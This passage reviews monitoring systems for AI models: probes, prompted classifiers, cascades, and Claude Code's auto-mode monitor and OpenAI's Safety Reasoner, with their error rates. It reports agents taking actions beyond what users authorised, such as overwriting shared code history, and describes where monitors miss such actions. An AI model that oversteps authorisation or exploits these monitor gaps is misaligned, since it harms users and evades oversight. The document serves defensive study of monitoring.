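This baseline matters little for the paper's main claims, which compare probes with fine-tuned classifiers. The running-average probe performed about as well as a classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model. The method of retraining only the main model's last layer uses about 4% and performed slightly better than a classifier that uses 25%. Cunningham and colleagues call the figures for their own methods illustrative, because the actual figures depend on confidential details of the model. A better prompt or a reasoning monitor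 could overturn a claim that probes beat prompting, but it would not change these comparisons.

### A baseline that only says yes or no

Some recent models include a small extra layer that drafts the next few tokens for speculative decoding. Zhang and colleagues turned this layer into a classifier by training a few artificial prompt tokens and a final set of weights, which add up to fewer than 21,000 parameters per task. They tested the classifier on three Qwen3.5 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, and compared it with GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the range over all versions of the method. Guessing would give 50%.

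| Task | GPT-5.4-mini | Method on Qwen3.5 | Method on MiniCPM4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request contradicts the developer's instructions | 80.3 | 87.6–92.3 | 75.5–78.3 |
| Reasoning repeats itself | 51.5 | 87.5–91.5 | 85.0–87.0 |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 53.0 | 81.5–85.0 | 64.5–66.5 |
| Prompt is unsafe | 78.1 | 74.5–78.2 | 64.2–65.8 |

On some tasks, Zhang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that their probes "consistently outperform" GPT-5.4-mini. On unsafe prompts, the best probe leads by 0.1 percentage points on 500 test prompts, far too little to distinguish from chance, and most of the probes score lower than GPT-5.4-mini. The MiniCPM probes also score lower on contradictory instructions.

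The probes beat GPT-5.4-mini by a large margin only on the two tasks about reasoning, where GPT-5.4-mini does little better than guessing. The larger model, GPT-5.4, labelled the examples for these tasks using a written rubric. The probes could learn how GPT-5.4 applies the rubric from almost 5,000 labelled examples, while GPT-5.4-mini had only a prompt.

A written yes or no can also leave out information that the model's probabilities contain. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for every repetitive text and 0.1 for every other text. It will normally answer "no" each time, so it scores 50% on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two classes perfectly. Log-likelihood scoring of GPT-5.4-mini could therefore have shown a much smaller gap, or confirmed that the model cannot do the task. Reasoning might also have changed the result, since finding a loop in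 a text of several thousand tokens requires many comparisons.

One variant of the method compares the logits of "yes" and "no" instead of using trained weights for the final step. On Qwen3.5-9B, this was 2.0 points better at detecting repetition and 2.4 points worse at detecting unsafe prompts. This suggests that after suitable training, comparing two token probabilities can work about as well as a purpose-built classifier.

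The method needs thousands of training examples for each task, and an operator may not have that many for a new kind of harm. It transferred reasonably well in one test, where a version trained on one set of unsafe prompts reached 79.0% on another, while a type of probe that needs more compute fell from 80.5% to 69.0%.

### Who can read the probabilities

In these four papers, only the companies that built the closed models used log-likelihood scoring on them. Tillman and Mossing had direct access to GPT-4o, and Cunningham and colleagues had direct access to Claude. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Cornell Tech, used GPT-5.4-mini through OpenAI's public interface and recorded its answers.

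McKenzie and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring only on open models that they ran themselves. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 only with reasoning and do not explain why. Claude's weights are not public. DeepSeek V3's are, but the model has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need more than four times the 160 gigabytes of GPU memory on the largest machine they list for prompted baselines. An operator can therefore have a model's weights but lack the hardware to run it.

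Some interfaces return probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, as Gulati, Wunder and others found. This is usually enough for single-token labels such as "1" and "0". Scoring "high-stakes" against "low-stakes" is harder because it requires the probabilities of words that the program supplies, and these interfaces give probabilities only for the words the model generates and their most probable alternatives.

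Access to token probabilities is also less useful if the closed model reasons before it answers, even when that reasoning is hidden from the user, because the probability of its verdict will then often be close to 0 or 1.

An operator without access to token probabilities can randomly sample a one-word verdict many times and count the answers to get a score. Each answer is one token long, so this is much faster than repeatedly generating a chain of thought. But the score is just as coarse as a count of reasoned verdicts, and the provider may charge for the full prompt each time.

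The other option is an open model, though it may be a weaker monitor than the best closed one. Activation probes are even more restricted because they need the model's internal activations. Access to token probabilities can differ between models from the same provider and can change over time, so an operator should check the current documentation for the exact model before designing a monitor that relies on them.

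### How a cascade divides the work

Suppose the first stage of a cascade takes 0.1 seconds and passes 4% of messages to a second stage that reasons for 5 seconds. The average delay is

0.1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.3 seconds

The 0.3-second wait is an average of 0.1 seconds for 96% of messages and 5.1 seconds for the other 4%. An operator who wants every reply to start within 2 seconds would miss that target for one message in 25, even though the average wait meets it. Most of the users who sent those messages will have done nothing wrong, because harmful messages are rare.

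Cunningham and colleagues calculate a cascade's computation in the same way. They multiply the computation the second stage uses by the share of harmless messages that reach it, then add the computation the first stage uses. If a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the second stage and passes on 5% of messages, the cascade uses 5.1% as much as running the second stage on every message. With a large fine-tuned classifier as the second stage, their best cascades reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

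The second stage cannot catch a harmful message that the first stage fails to flag, because it never receives that message. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful messages and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 95%. Operators therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false flags, which makes more users wait. The second stage removes most of these false flags. If the first stage flags 4% of harmless messages and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the final false-positive rate is 0.2%.

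A cascade can occasionally do better than its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues saw small gains, which they attribute to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so that the first stage removes some harmless messages the second would have flagged. They measured this on a fixed set of test messages and did not test the system against people who adapt to it.

McKenzie and colleagues instead send the second stage the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the two stages' scores. This beat the probe alone with most second stages, but a prompted Gemma-3-1B made the results much worse. Tillman and Mossing applied both a probe and a prompted model to every text, and the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

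McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend their selection rule for real deployments. One problem is that half of their test conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the rule would send the second stage cases that need no review.

### Claude Code's auto mode

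Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that makes the decision instead of the user.

Many actions do not reach the monitor, a prompted classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent can read and search files without being checked, and can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the monitor, which reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool outputs, the monitor did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

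In the first stage, the classifier writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is prompted to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage uses the same prompt with a different final instruction, and the classifier reasons before deciding. Almost all the prompt is cached by then, so nearly all the added delay should come from writing the reasoning. Anthropic describes the first stage as producing a decision rather than a score, so its output is a plain generated verdict.

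| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of the 850 harmless actions that the first stage blocks, the second stage allows about 810. It also allows about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage caught. This trade-off may be worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the actions the first stage blocks are dangerous, compared with 17% for the full system.

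The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better prompts but found none whose benefits outweighed the side effects.

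These figures show that reasoning removes false alarms, but not that a cascade is the best way to remove them. Anthropic could instead have used the first token's probability as a score and raised the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%. In the Apple study, scores taken without reasoning caught more harmful text at strict thresholds than scores taken after reasoning. But working out what a user has authorised takes several steps, so reasoning may well be more useful for Anthropic's task. Only a test of both approaches on the same actions would show which works better.

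Anthropic does not give delays in seconds. With the times from the earlier example and 8.5% of actions flagged, the delay would average about 0.5 seconds per action. An agent that takes 100 actions would wait 52 seconds, over 40 of them for the eight or nine actions that need reasoning.

A false alarm is less disruptive here than in a chat service, because when the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

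A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, compares the monitor with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and missed only six that testers caught.

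The result supports the view that people stop reading frequent requests. It probably overstates the advantage over a careful user, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while in most of the real cases that auto mode missed, the question was whether the user had agreed.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy, reasons about how it applies to a piece of content, and labels the content. In October 2025 the company released two open models that work the same way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that such models can take too much time and computation to check everything on a platform. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner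 to assess. In some cases it lets the conversation continue while Safety Reasoner works, and intervenes if the content turns out to be unsafe.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives biology and self-harm as examples of subjects for which a small, high-recall classifier finds relevant content and Safety Reasoner then determines how the system should respond. The first stage is a trained classifier like those in OpenAI's public moderation service, so it uses neither prompting method. Its task is also easier than that of the first stage of auto mode, because it only has to recognise the subject, and the second stage judges harm.

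OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches. When it releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and a lot of reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Changing a written policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also checks the output of image generation and the video generator Sora 2 step by step, and blocks unsafe results in real time. Written reasoning can therefore be fast enough when the main system is slow.

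OpenAI does not publish error rates or delays for the separate stages, but it does report the reasoning models' accuracy on an internal test. Each model applies several policies to the same text and has to get every label right. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of texts, the larger open model on 46.3% and the smaller one on 43.6%. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on only 46.3% of texts.

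OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is a reasoning model. It suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.
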